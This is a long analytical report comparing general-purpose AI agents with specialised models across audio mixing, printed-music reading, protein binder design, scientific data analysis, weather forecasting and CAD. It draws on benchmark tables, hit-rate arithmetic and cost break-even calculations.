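| Kimi K3 | 83.8% | 47.1% | 33.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 76.0% | 42.6% | 32.8% |

All three models followed exact instructions well but not perfectly. Claude once set a compressor, which evens out loudness, to react in 250 milliseconds instead of the specified 0.5. When an instruction only described a sound, the models usually changed the audio in the right direction but often by too much or too little.

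The low scores for described sounds are partly due to the test. To bring a singer forward, an engineer can raise the voice or lower the accompaniment, but only results close to the chosen version score well. Listeners also disagree about what a description means, which is the subject of *One Prompt, Many Sounds* (2026), a study of equalisation by language models.

The agents also worked without hearing the song. They could write programs to measure the audio, but did so in only seven of 990 cases, and never after an edit. In 28 cases, Wang and Li then told DeepSeek to measure the audio before editing. The average number of tool calls rose from 11 to 19, but the results did not clearly improve. Measuring before a mixing edit can't show whether the edit worked. EditAgent, by contrast, benefited from measuring its image edits afterwards.

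Feedback from the software helped DeepSeek follow exact instructions. It set 97.7% of the controls correctly when it could inspect the project and revise its edits, compared with 72.1% when it had to submit a single program without seeing the result.

All 110 edits come from one song, and the experiment includes no trained mixing model and no listening test. The results support using agents to carry out an engineer's precise instructions, but they don't show whether agents mix better or worse than specialised systems.

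### Reading printed scores

Reading printed music is the one task here with test scores for both leading general-purpose models and specialised ones. The system receives a picture of a page and writes the music in an editable format. Small visual details matter because moving a note by half the space between two lines changes its pitch. The printed music for a string quartet is especially dense because it shows four instruments playing at once.

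Yang, Ebert and colleagues (2025), in *LEGATO*, trained a specialised model on more than 214,000 images of scores. They tested it on 252 pages of string quartets, both as scans and as clean images made by notation software. The error measure, OMR-NED, counts the insertions I and deletions D needed to correct the result:

OMR-NED = (I + D) / (N₁ + N₂)

N₁ is the number of musical symbols in the model's version, and N₂ is the number in the correct version. If a passage has 100 symbols and the model misreads ten, correcting each mistake takes one deletion and one insertion, so the error is 20/200, or 10%.

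In September, OpenAI reported results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol as 1 − OMR-NED, so a perfect score is 1. The table shows the other results converted to the same scale. SMT++ is an older specialised model for piano music.

| System | Type | Scans | Clean images | Image type not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | – | – | 0.84 |
| LEGATO | Specialised | 0.417 | 0.674 | – |
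| GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose | – | – | 0.19 |
| SMT++ | Specialised | 0.052 | 0.057 | – |
| GPT-5 | General-purpose | 0.027 | 0.025 | – |

This is the closest to a single-shot comparison. OpenAI cites LEGATO and the same quartet collection but doesn't specify the type of image used. If OpenAI used the same pages and scoring, Astra beat LEGATO by at least 0.17, and by 0.42 if Astra read the scans. GPT-5 often replied that the page was illegible until Yang and colleagues instructed it to always guess.

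Astra's improvement over Sol probably comes largely from better vision, which would also help explain its large gain on ScreenSpot-Pro.

However, newer specialised models may read quartets better than Astra. Kim, Liu and colleagues trained small models on quartets and tested them on different pieces from the same collection (*A Dataset and Benchmark for Optical Music Recognition of String Quartet Scores*, 2026). The best model's error was 3.6% on clean images and 5.9% on scans, equivalent to scores of 0.964 and 0.941.

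Those models had an easier task, because other software had already cut each page into single lines of music, and Kim and colleagues left out very tall or long examples. Training on quartets also seems to have made much of the difference, because cropping alone doesn't explain the result. LEGATO's error rates on the same single lines were 51% and 75%, higher than on full pages. Nobody has yet reported testing Astra and these models on the same images.

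Even at a score of 0.84, a page with 500 symbols would need roughly 80 corrections. Notation software can find some of the mistakes by checking that each bar has the right number of beats, but this check misses notes that have the right length and the wrong pitch.

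## Protein design and scientific software

CAD software can calculate exactly where a hole will be, but no conventional program can reliably predict whether a new protein will fold and attach to its target. Specialised models have learned to estimate this from large collections of natural proteins, so they contain knowledge that an agent can't get from conventional software. General-purpose models can now do some design steps themselves, but the highest laboratory success rates come from specialised models or agents that use them throughout.

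### How scientists design a binding protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and living things mostly use 20 kinds of them. The chain folds into a 3D shape that largely determines what the protein does. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, the target, and blocking or activating it. A protein that attaches to a target in this way is called a *binder*. To design one, a scientist has to find a chain whose folded shape fits part of the target's surface. Even a small binder of 60 amino acids has 20⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, possible sequences, which is too many to test.

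The usual process has four steps:

1. A model proposes a *backbone*, the path of the chain through space without its amino acids. RFdiffusion, for example, does this by diffusion, starting from random positions next to the target.
2. A second model, such as ProteinMPNN, chooses amino acids that are likely to fold into that backbone.
3. A structure predictor, such as AlphaFold, Boltz-2 or ESMFold2, predicts the shape of the new chain together with its target. Software discards the design if the prediction differs from the plan or if the predictor has low confidence that the two will attach.
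4. A laboratory makes the remaining proteins and measures whether they bind.

The *hit rate* is the number of designs that bind divided by the number tested in the laboratory. It excludes designs that failed the third step.

A structure predictor is a weaker check than a compiler or a geometry kernel, because it is a trained model and can assign high confidence to a wrong structure. Laboratory tests are reliable, but their results take weeks.

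The specialised models learn from the sequences of natural proteins. If two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a change in one during evolution often comes with a change in the other, so the sequences of related proteins contain clues about their shape. Biohub, a research institute that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund, trained its language model ESMC on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, and the structure predictor ESMFold2 builds on ESMC. The same release included a map of 6.8 billion proteins, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026).

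### What GPT-6.2 designed

OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a specialised model that the company trained on protein data. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, instead describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the 3D structures of five human proteins (PD-L1, IL-7Rα, TrkA, VEGF-A and IL-17A) and designed *minibinders*, very small binders, for each. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), describes its work on IL-7Rα. The model first proposed how a minibinder might interact with the target, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction.

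Specialised models did the next two steps. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, SolubleMPNN, a version of ProteinMPNN, supplied the amino acid sequences, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 filtered the candidates. OpenAI's laboratory partner Onava then tested 322 designs, and 35 bound, a hit rate of 10.9%. GPT-6.2 therefore replaced RFdiffusion but not the other specialised models.

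The second experiment tested the sequence step. GPT-6.2 received the structures of existing binders and wrote new amino acid sequences for them. Faisal reports that 85% of the designs for MDM2 and 62% of those for VEGF-A bound their targets. The median design differed from the original binder in 43% of its amino acids for MDM2 and 50% for VEGF-A.

The model also redesigned parts of antibodies. It rewrote the three binding loops in each of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 versions (70%) bound. Of 272 fragments based on five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher than 10.9% mainly because the model started from structures known to work instead of inventing a backbone for a new binder, which is harder.

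Neither experiment shows that the proteins would work as medicines. Faisal notes that the preprint gives no figures for binding strength, potency or toxicity.

### Designing a shape and predicting one

GPT-6.2 can propose a new protein shape, but OpenAI's models are poor at predicting the shape of an existing protein from its sequence. Researchers measure such predictions with the TM-score:

TM = (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

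L is the length of the protein, dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of amino acid i, and d₀ is a scale that depends on the length. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a score above about 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right. OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38, compared with 0.93 for ESMFold2.

The likely reason is that a designer can choose an easy shape, while a predictor has to deal with whatever nature produced. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) points out that most computer-designed binders are bundles of α-helices, which are coils. A coil has a simple formula. Each amino acid in an α-helix turns the chain by about 100° and moves it forward by 0.15 nanometres, so the approximate position of amino acid k is

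(0.23 cos 100°k, 0.23 sin 100°k, 0.15k) nanometres

An agent can write the formula for a coiled chain in one line, much as it can place the spokes of a wheel in Blender. It can also control the number of coils, and OpenAI reports that its models followed such written requests almost perfectly. But the formula doesn't specify which amino acids will make the chain fold into those coils, or whether the result will bind. OpenAI used specialised models to answer both questions in the first experiment.

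The newest general-purpose models may be improving at designing harder shapes. On MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the requirements for both the feature and the overall shape. The figure was 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly lower for GPT-6.2. But RFdiffusion dates from 2023, and nobody has tested these designs in a laboratory. OpenAI wrote in its post on GPT-4b micro that computer evaluations of protein models are "often of limited value".

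GPT-6.2 also scored 93% on PoseBusters, which tests whether a model can predict how a small molecule sits in a protein. The specialised model DiffDock-L scored 50%. Here, too, OpenAI warns that some of its benchmark scores may partly reflect memorisation, because the correct structures were public.

### What a hit rate depends on

The original RFdiffusion paper reported a hit rate of 19% on five targets, one of which, IL-7Rα, was also in OpenAI's test. More recent specialised systems have higher reported rates. BindCraft, which designs binders by running AlphaFold in reverse, achieved 10% to 100%, depending on the target, according to its developers. Chai Discovery reported 68% for minibinders from its model Chai-2, but about 16% for antibodies, which are harder to design.

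| System | Type | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 with specialised sequence and filter models | Hybrid | 10.9% |
| RFdiffusion, with specialised sequence and filter models | Specialised | 19% |
| BindCraft | Specialised | 10–100%, by target |
| Chai-2, minibinders | Specialised | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with specialised models, all targets in one session | Hybrid | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview with specialised models, all targets in one session | Hybrid | 26.7% |
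| Claude Mythos Preview with specialised models, one target per session | Hybrid | 35.1% |

The table can't serve as a ranking, because each team chose its own targets, filters and definition of a hit.

Hit rates varied widely by target. Of OpenAI's 35 hits, 18 were for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If the laboratory tested about 64 designs per target, the hit rate was roughly 28% for IL-17A and less than 2% for TrkA. Without IL-17A, the overall rate would fall to about 7%. Anthropic's rates also varied by target, from 0% to 90%.

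Claims about how many targets a system can handle depend on the number of designs tested per target, because testing more designs makes it easier to find a binder for every target. If each design for a difficult target has a 2% chance of binding, independently of the others, a laboratory that tests 64 of them has a 73% chance of finding at least one binder (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). With 20 tests, the chance is 33%.

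A stricter filter can raise the hit rate without any improvement in the generator. The formula for checkers in programming applies here too, with p as the share of good designs and f as the share of bad ones that pass. But a protein filter also rejects some good designs. If it passes a share s of them, the hit rate is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose 1% of generated designs bind their target. A filter that passes 80% of the binders and 5% of the other designs gives a hit rate of 14%. A stricter filter that passes 50% of the binders and 1% of the others gives 34%, but it discards more binders. A team with cheap computing can make up for that loss by generating more designs. OpenAI says of its own result that the hit rate depends heavily on how strictly a team filters its designs and how it defines binding.

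Binding is also a matter of degree. Scientists describe its strength by the dissociation constant K_D. When there is plenty of binder at concentration c, the share of target molecules with a binder attached is

c / (c + K_D)

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a K_D of 10 nanomolar occupies half of the target molecules, while one with a K_D of 1,000 nanomolar occupies only 1%. At 10,000 nanomolar, the two binders occupy 99.9% and 91%, so a laboratory that tests at high concentrations may count both as hits. Anthropic calls a binder strong if its K_D is below 10 nanomolar, but its overall hit rates also include much weaker binders.

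### Claude with a full set of specialised models

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which Claude, working as an agent, designed minibinders for 15 targets using specialised models at every step. Claude chose where on each target the minibinders should attach, ran backbone generators, sequence models and structure predictors, and revised the designs over several rounds. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) lists RFdiffusion3, PXDesign, Genie, ProteinMPNN and Protenix among the models Claude used. People approved access requests and fixed infrastructure problems but gave no scientific advice after the work began.

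Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound, covering 14 of the 15 targets, and Claude found strong binders for at least six targets. None of its 90 designs for maltose-binding protein had confirmed binding; that protein's smooth, water-loving surface gives a binder little to attach to.

Anthropic compares these results with a typical hit rate of 10 to 15%, which it calculated from a public database of designs by many groups. The best comparison with people comes from RBX1, a target in one of Adaptyv's design competitions. Mythos Preview's hit rate on RBX1 was 40%, compared with 3.7% among the human entrants, and its top design bound more tightly than the winning entry. The entrants did not necessarily have the same tools or as much computing power, so this comparison can't isolate Claude's contribution.

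Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, gives most of the credit to ESMFold2, which was only a few months old. Wilke draws on a video by Brandon Frenz, a biochemist who has long designed binders. Frenz found that the main difference from earlier pipelines was that ESMFold2 scored the designs, and that Anthropic's instructions to Claude specified this. On this account, a human expert picked the decisive tool and Claude carried out the plan. Horsman likewise describes the instructions, about 30,000 tokens long, as a guide to running a design campaign, including which tools to use and which scores to trust.

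ESMFold2 can't fully explain the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's hit rates, because OpenAI also used it as a filter. The backbone generators, the number of candidates, the laboratory's threshold or the targets may explain the rest. Four of OpenAI's five targets were also in Anthropic's set, so a laboratory could settle part of the question by testing both companies' designs for those targets in the same way. A third batch of designs, made by a fixed script with the same tools as Claude, would show how much the agent adds.

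The agent also added a lot of cost. When Claude worked on one target at a time, Anthropic allowed up to 2,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips per target, worth up to $10,000 according to its *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). When Claude worked on all the targets in one session, it had up to 12,500 hours in total. The higher hit rate for single-target sessions may therefore come partly from extra computing.

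According to Wilke, a user could spend $20,000 on binders with Claude, or get binders of similar quality for less than $200 by running the right tools directly. Frenz is building a platform that sells easy access to such tools, so the lower figure comes from a competitor. That figure also leaves out the time a newcomer would need to learn which tools to use.

### Agents in other scientific software

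Scientific agents had combined specialised models with ordinary software before these experiments. The Virtual Lab, which researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub presented in 2024, used a team of agents based on GPT-4o, with one acting as the lead scientist. To modify known nanobodies against the coronavirus that causes COVID-19, the agents combined a protein language model and a version of AlphaFold with Rosetta, a conventional program that estimates a protein's energy. Of the 92 new versions, two bound better to recent variants of the virus. Biomni, another Stanford system, gives a single agent about 150 biological tools and 59 databases, which it combines by writing code.

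Terminal-Bench Science extends the Terminal-Bench approach to scientific work. In the launch results for Astra, OpenAI gives these scores on its early version, 0.1:

| Model | Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4% |

Astra scored almost three times as high as Sol. Its gains on OpenAI's biology tests were far smaller, from 32.3% to 37.1% on GeneBench Pro and from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench. Astra probably improved more at carrying out long computer jobs than at biology. All five entries are general-purpose models, so the scores don't show how a specialised scientific model would do.

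Training for one field seems to make little difference on tests of data analysis. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. The general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%.

Sometimes an agent can do without the expert tool altogether. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check a compound, without the manufacturers' software. One was a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which records a fading radio signal from the hydrogen atoms in a sample. A standard calculation, the Fourier transform, separates the signal s(t) into its frequencies ν:

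S(ν) = ∫ s(t) e^(−2πiνt) dt

Each group of hydrogen atoms produces a peak at a frequency that depends on the atoms' surroundings. Claude processed the data and counted the hydrogens producing each of 18 peaks in 23 minutes, and its counts closely matched the laboratory's.

The other file, from an instrument that separates a sample and weighs its components, was in an undocumented format. Claude worked out the format and confirmed its reading by reproducing the instrument's totals for all 2,664 scans. It calculated the sample's purity as 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

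Claude made one notable error. Four peaks should have shrunk or vanished in a follow-up NMR measurement, and Claude first reported that all four had vanished. Its own check showed that only two had. The experiment used only one routine sample, but it shows that an agent can replace this kind of software because the calculation is standard textbook material and the file contains totals that can confirm the result.

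### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting shows that a specialised model can be worth using even when an agent could run a conventional program for the same task. Conventional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how air, heat and moisture move through it, which requires a supercomputer. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a model trained on about four decades of weather records, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. In its developers' 2023 tests, it was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

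GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now, x_t, and six hours ago, x_(t−1), and predicts the state six hours ahead:

x_(t+1) = f(x_t, x_(t−1))

GraphCast forecasts the weather in steps, treating each prediction as the current state for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Each state contains 227 values for each of about a million places, or roughly 235 million numbers. A general-purpose model can't work through that many numbers in text. It could write its own forecasting program, but the program would have to match software that specialists have improved for decades, and GraphCast already beats that software on most measures.

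An agent can still prepare the inputs for a forecast and use the results. If a wind-farm operator asks when to schedule repairs, the agent can fetch the latest observations, run GraphCast, extract the wind speeds at the site and compare them with the limits for working on a turbine. It could also run a conventional forecast and warn the operator if the two differ.

### When the generator becomes a tool

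An agent has good reason to call a specialised model when the model's knowledge comes from huge numbers of examples and nobody can reduce it to a short program. Protein folding and weather prediction meet this condition, but NMR signal processing doesn't. Speed also matters. A structure predictor can check a design in seconds or minutes, whereas a laboratory test takes weeks, so even an imperfect prediction is valuable.

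Agents may be taking over backbone design from specialised models. GPT-6.2 has produced working binders without RFdiffusion, though with a low success rate. If laboratory tests confirm the newer model's MotifBench results, agents may no longer need a backbone generator for many designs. They would still need a structure predictor unless general-purpose models improve, because these models score 0.38 on a task where ESMFold2 scores 0.93.

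An agent is optional when the work is routine. A laboratory that designs binders every week can put the same specialised models into a fixed script instead of paying for an agent to plan each run. An agent is more useful to a biologist who doesn't know the tools, or for a target on which the usual settings fail. However, Anthropic restricted protein design in its general-access Claude Fable 5 because of the risk of misuse, so many of those biologists could not use it for this work.

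General-purpose models can also improve specialised ones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an internal model had rewritten the code of more than 30 open biology models in just under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. Anthropic released the faster code, so laboratories can use it with or without an agent.

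## Why agents lead in some fields and specialised models in others

General agents lead in software and mechanical parts, and specialised models lead in protein structure and weather. In most other fields, the two are close or hybrids lead. The table gives the most direct result for each kind of work. "None" under comparison means the test did not compare the two approaches.

| Field | Who leads now | Test | Comparison | Cost and time |
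|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | General agents | Terminal-Bench 4.0: Astra 57.9%, no specialised entrant | None | – |
| Formal proofs | Level | 2025 Putnam contest: Numina-Lean-Agent and AxiomProver both 12 of 12 | Agent | Hardest problem: 34 hours for the agent, under 9 for AxiomProver |
| Mechanical parts | General agents | BenchCAD 1: Opus 5.5 0.962, CADENA 0.910 | Agent | About $3 and 14 minutes per part for Astra, on another test |
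| 3D objects | Level | Procedura's 36 objects: agent 0.828, TRELLIS.2 0.810 | Agent | About 15 minutes for a similar agent, a minute at most for TRELLIS.2 |
| 3D editing | General agents | EditHero: Opus 5.5 0.62, VoxHammer 0.36 | Agent | 149 seconds against 49 |
| Image editing | Hybrids, narrowly | EdiVal: EditAgent 62.6, best image model alone 59.8 | Hybrid | Roughly ten times the computing for the hybrid |
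| Writing notes | Hybrid | Musicality out of 5: hybrid 3.52, agents 2.92, generator 1.69 | Hybrid | $92 for the agents' 238 pieces, $2 plus computing for the hybrid |
| Finished songs | Generators, unopposed | Listening tests between generators | None | – |
| Reading printed scores | Unclear | Astra 0.84, LEGATO 0.67 at best, newer trained models 0.96 on easier images | Single-shot | – |
| Protein binders | Specialised models | Hit rates on different targets: Chai-2 68%, Claude with specialised models 35%, GPT-6.2 with specialised models 11% | Hybrid, unmatched | $20,000 with Claude, under $200 with the tools alone, by a competitor's estimate |
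| Protein structure | Specialised models | TM-score: ESMFold2 0.93, OpenAI's best model 0.38 | Single-shot | Seconds or minutes for a structure predictor |
| Weather | Specialised models | GraphCast beat the conventional forecast on 90% of measures | None | Under a minute on one chip |

Wherever the table has a time for both routes, the specialised system was faster.

### Checkers and code

In programming, results can be checked quickly, the output is code, the tools calculate exactly, and general-purpose models learn from text and code that contain plenty of examples. Weather forecasting differs on all four points, including the last, because its plentiful public records are measurements rather than text. Since all four conditions differ at once, comparing these two fields can't show which one matters. Fields that meet only some of the conditions are more useful.

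One explanation is that agents do well where a checker can identify their mistakes. Evidence from the proof assistant Lean supports this, because general-purpose models clearly beat the whole-proof provers only when they could read Lean's error messages. Blender reports failed commands but not ugly shapes, and there the basic agent loop fixed the crashes but did little to improve the shapes.

But results in Lean also weaken this explanation. Lean is the most reliable checker in any of these fields, yet the trained Seed-Prover 1.5 beat AxProverBase on all three tests where both have a score. Checkers explain why systems that correct their work beat single-shot ones. But specialised models can use checkers too, so having one doesn't determine whether a general or a specialised model is the better choice. The checker's speed also matters. A laboratory assay checks a binder reliably but takes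 weeks, and an agent could compile a program thousands of times in that period.

Another explanation is that agents do well when they can write the result as code or a list of commands, as they can for brackets, wheels and flipped photographs. This would also explain their success in 3D editing, where an agent deletes a wagon's cover with one command and a generator rebuilds the wagon.

Agents seem to lead where a short rule can produce the result, and being able to write the result as text is not enough. A protein binder of 60 amino acids can be written as 60 letters, which is shorter than almost any Blender script, but nobody has a short rule for choosing the letters. An agent can also easily write a melody as text, but musicians preferred the system in which a trained model chose the notes.

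### Knowledge and exact numbers

General-purpose models may also be better at whatever their training data cover. On Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, with average scores of roughly 55 to 85%, and worst in education, with less than 25%. Sun and colleagues suspect that training includes far more tool-use tasks similar to programming than tasks from specialised professions. Agriculture isn't obviously similar to programming, so this can only be part of the reason.

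Protein structure also supports this explanation, because specialised models lead there and the relevant knowledge is in billions of sequences that no textbook summarises. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* describes a language model for working out what proteins do. ESM3, a specialised protein model, processes each protein first, so the language model doesn't have to learn protein biology from scratch.

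General agents lead in CAD despite a shortage of usable design data. Ataei, Askari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-to-CAD* that most professional design files are locked in proprietary formats, and that public collections mostly lack the construction steps. They argue that language models have learned from text what parts are for and what features they need, such as mounting holes in a bracket, and that CAD software can supply the geometry.

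General-purpose models also outscored science-specialised ones in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experiments that includes visual evidence. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and the four specialised ones averaged 25.0%. The gap may partly reflect which specialised models the researchers chose, since they tested only four.

The last explanation is that a geometric algorithm can measure exact dimensions, such as a hole's diameter, that a model might predict slightly wrong. The best evidence is CADMAGEDDON, in which a small Qwen model did better with fitting algorithms than in an ordinary harness.

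Taking numbers from a tool helps an agent only if those numbers are accurate. In weather forecasting, the specialised model GraphCast is usually more accurate than conventional programs, which have to approximate because they can't simulate every cloud.

In the table, agents mostly lead in fields where existing software contains the exact rules, and specialised models mostly lead where the knowledge exists only in large numbers of examples. Printed music is an exception, since Astra's better vision seems to have been enough without notation software. The pattern is plausible but not established, because the table covers only twelve fields, chosen by which tests were available.

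### What the bitter lesson predicts

The best-known argument for generality is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Search and learning methods, which could use ever more computing power, eventually outperformed those systems.

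In 1997, a chess computer using massive search defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton contrasts learning with hand-built knowledge and does not compare broad models with narrow ones. His argument therefore does not predict that general agents will replace specialised generators, which also learn from data. TRELLIS.2, for example, contains no hand-written rules for what a chair looks like. While developing GPT-4b micro, OpenAI found that protein models improved predictably with size and training data, much as language models do.

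The lesson can even favour one specialised model over a narrower one. The podcast Latent.Space applies it to biology in its announcement of an interview with Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, and says that ESMFold2 can beat systems built specifically to predict how antibodies attach to their targets.

Sutton's lesson counts more clearly against hand-built strategies such as the one in o1-ioi, which o3 made unnecessary. It also poses a problem for the use of agents, because a geometry kernel or a photo editor contains decades of human knowledge written as code. A defender of agents can reply that this knowledge sits outside the model, which can ignore a tool or write a better one. Claude, for example, read the chemists' instrument files without the manufacturers' software. CADMAGEDDON is closer to what Sutton warns about, because its designers decided in advance which shapes the algorithms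 can find.

### One model that improves in many fields

Another argument for general-purpose models is that one improvement helps in many fields at once. OpenAI presented Astra as an advance in computer use, software, science and professional work. Astra also read printed music far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it is not a music model.

The same effect appears in work on proteins. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (oaoage, 2026), GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, up from 0.41 for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's models succeeded in 18.9% of attempts to design a protein with a requested fold, compared with 17.1% for the specialised model Proteina.

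Hybrid systems, in which an agent directs a specialised generator, also benefit from better general-purpose models. *WeAgent-MMGenEdit* (2026) compares the image generator GPT-Image-2 on its own with the same generator directed by an agent. With Claude Opus 5 as the agent, every reported score for generating and editing images rose, by between 2 and 40 points. Every score was also higher with Opus 5 than with the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, although the generator was the same.

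But the gains are uneven. On LifeSciBench, Astra barely improved on Sol. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found no overall leader among the general-purpose models of August 2026. Claude Fable 5 led one test of repository-level coding by more than 15 points, Sol led on terminal work, and Opus 5 led on unfamiliar puzzles. On the paper's tests, switching between only Fable 5 and Sol gained as much as choosing the best model for every task.

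Specialised training can also damage general abilities, though the damage may be reversible. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) examines a version of Goedel-Prover that had almost completely lost the ability to call ordinary software tools after its training on proofs. Training it on as few as 100 examples of using a search tool for Lean restored much of that ability, including for tools unrelated to mathematics. If that holds elsewhere, a developer can add the agent loop to a specialised model with fairly little extra training.

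### Price, private data and missing senses

The simplest argument for specialised models is that they cost less to run. Xu and colleagues tested seven image-editing agents, including EditAgent, with FLUX.2-klein as their image model. The agents used 9 to 14 times as much computing as the image model alone, and scored 0.6 to 6.3 points higher out of 100 after three requests. A shop that edits a million product photographs might reasonably do without that gain. Astra's results on coding tests suggest that agents are getting cheaper, but generators can get cheaper too.

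Private data may also be an advantage, but more for their owner than for either approach. A manufacturer with decades of design files can train a specialised model that no competitor can copy, but it could also train a general-purpose model on those files or let a general agent search them. Searching works for a few hundred past bracket designs but wouldn't work for weather records, because a model can't read billions of measurements.

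Text also leaves out much of what people learn through their senses. In *Zero-to-CAD*, the agent sometimes put holes in the wrong place or made walls so thin that a part fell into pieces. Ataei and colleagues attribute these errors to the agent reasoning from text without a sense of space. They didn't give it pictures because models in their early tests couldn't reliably spot such faults. Newer models see better and can measure what they can't see, so this objection to using agents has weakened for CAD. It remains stronger for sound, as the agents in the mixing experiment never heard the song.

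### A worked example of cost

The price of a system is only part of what a finished part costs, because somebody may have to repair the result. On Parametric CAD Bench, Chen and colleagues recorded $317.81 in model fees for Astra's 100 tasks, or $3.18 each, and an average time of 14.4 minutes, including setup and scoring. They tested no specialised generator, so the example needs some assumptions:

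- Astra's average cost and time apply to this part. The fees exclude some computing and hosting costs.
- A generator charges $0.20 per part and takes one minute.
- A designer costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, and does other work while either system runs.
- The designer can repair either result to the same standard.

If the agent's part needs A minutes of repair and the generator's part needs G minutes, the two routes cost the same when

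3.18 + A = 0.20 + G

so G − A = 2.98. The agent is cheaper if it saves the designer more than about three minutes. If Astra's part needs ten minutes of repair, for example, the generator's part can need up to 13 before it becomes the more expensive choice.

If the designer sits and waits, however, the agent wastes an extra 13.4 minutes of paid time and has to save 16.4 minutes of repair to break even. The table shows the same calculation for other wages.

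| Designer's cost per hour | Repair time the agent must save, if the designer works meanwhile | If the designer waits |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 8.9 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| $60 | 3.0 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| $120 | 1.5 minutes | 14.9 minutes |

The agent is clearly the better choice for a bracket that has to fit a machine, because a generated mesh would probably need a complete rebuild in CAD software, which takes far longer than three minutes. A generator such as Arko-T, which writes an editable CAD program, is a closer competitor. For rocks in the background of a video game, neither tool's output may need repair, and the generator saves about $30,000 on 10,000 rocks.

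The designer could also spend the agent's $3.18 on about 16 generated parts and keep the best one. Looking at each for 15 seconds would add $4 in the designer's time, but an automatic checker would remove most of that expense.

*Benchmarks for AI Models and Agents on CAD Tasks*, by hodgesj, reports that 100 attempts on the first version of the benchmark cost between $3 and $170, depending on the system. The cheapest agent, at three cents per attempt, would cost less than the generator assumed here, though its output may need more repair.

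### How agents train their competitors

A slow agent can produce the examples that a fast specialised model needs for training. *Zero-to-CAD* is the clearest case. Ataei and colleagues wanted CAD programs with named dimensions and construction steps, and had an agent write them:

1. The general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b wrote short descriptions of parts in 65 categories, usually 200 at a time so that it would avoid repeating itself.
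2. For each description, it wrote a CadQuery program, ran it, read any errors, searched the documentation and tried again. Its instructions forbade it to simplify a part just to make the program work.
3. Software accepted only a single connected solid with at least seven faces that exported correctly to two standard file formats.

Only 22.3% of the parts passed on the first attempt, but after about a week on Autodesk's idle computers, the agent had produced 999,633 working programs.

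The researchers used about 980,000 of them to train a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The model receives eight pictures of a part and writes a program in one pass. They compared it with GPT-5.2 on synthetic parts like those in the training data and on parts that people had designed. Neither model used tools. The published overlap scores (IoU) leave out programs that failed, so the last column multiplies each score by the share of programs that worked.

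| Parts | Model | Working programs | IoU, working programs only | IoU, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Trained Qwen | 82.1% | 0.747 | 0.613 |
| Synthetic | GPT-5.2 | 72.2% | 0.485 | 0.350 |
| Human-designed | Trained Qwen | 61.0% | 0.377 | 0.230 |
| Human-designed | GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 0.344 | 0.228 |

In this single-shot comparison, the small model was far ahead of GPT-5.2 on familiar kinds of parts and level with it on human designs. Before the training, only 6.6% of its programs for synthetic parts worked. The agent's examples greatly improved the model, but much of the benefit did not carry over to human designs. A likely reason, given in *FllumaOne* (2026), which presents another CAD dataset, is that a model trained on synthetic programs also learns patterns specific to the procedure that produced them.

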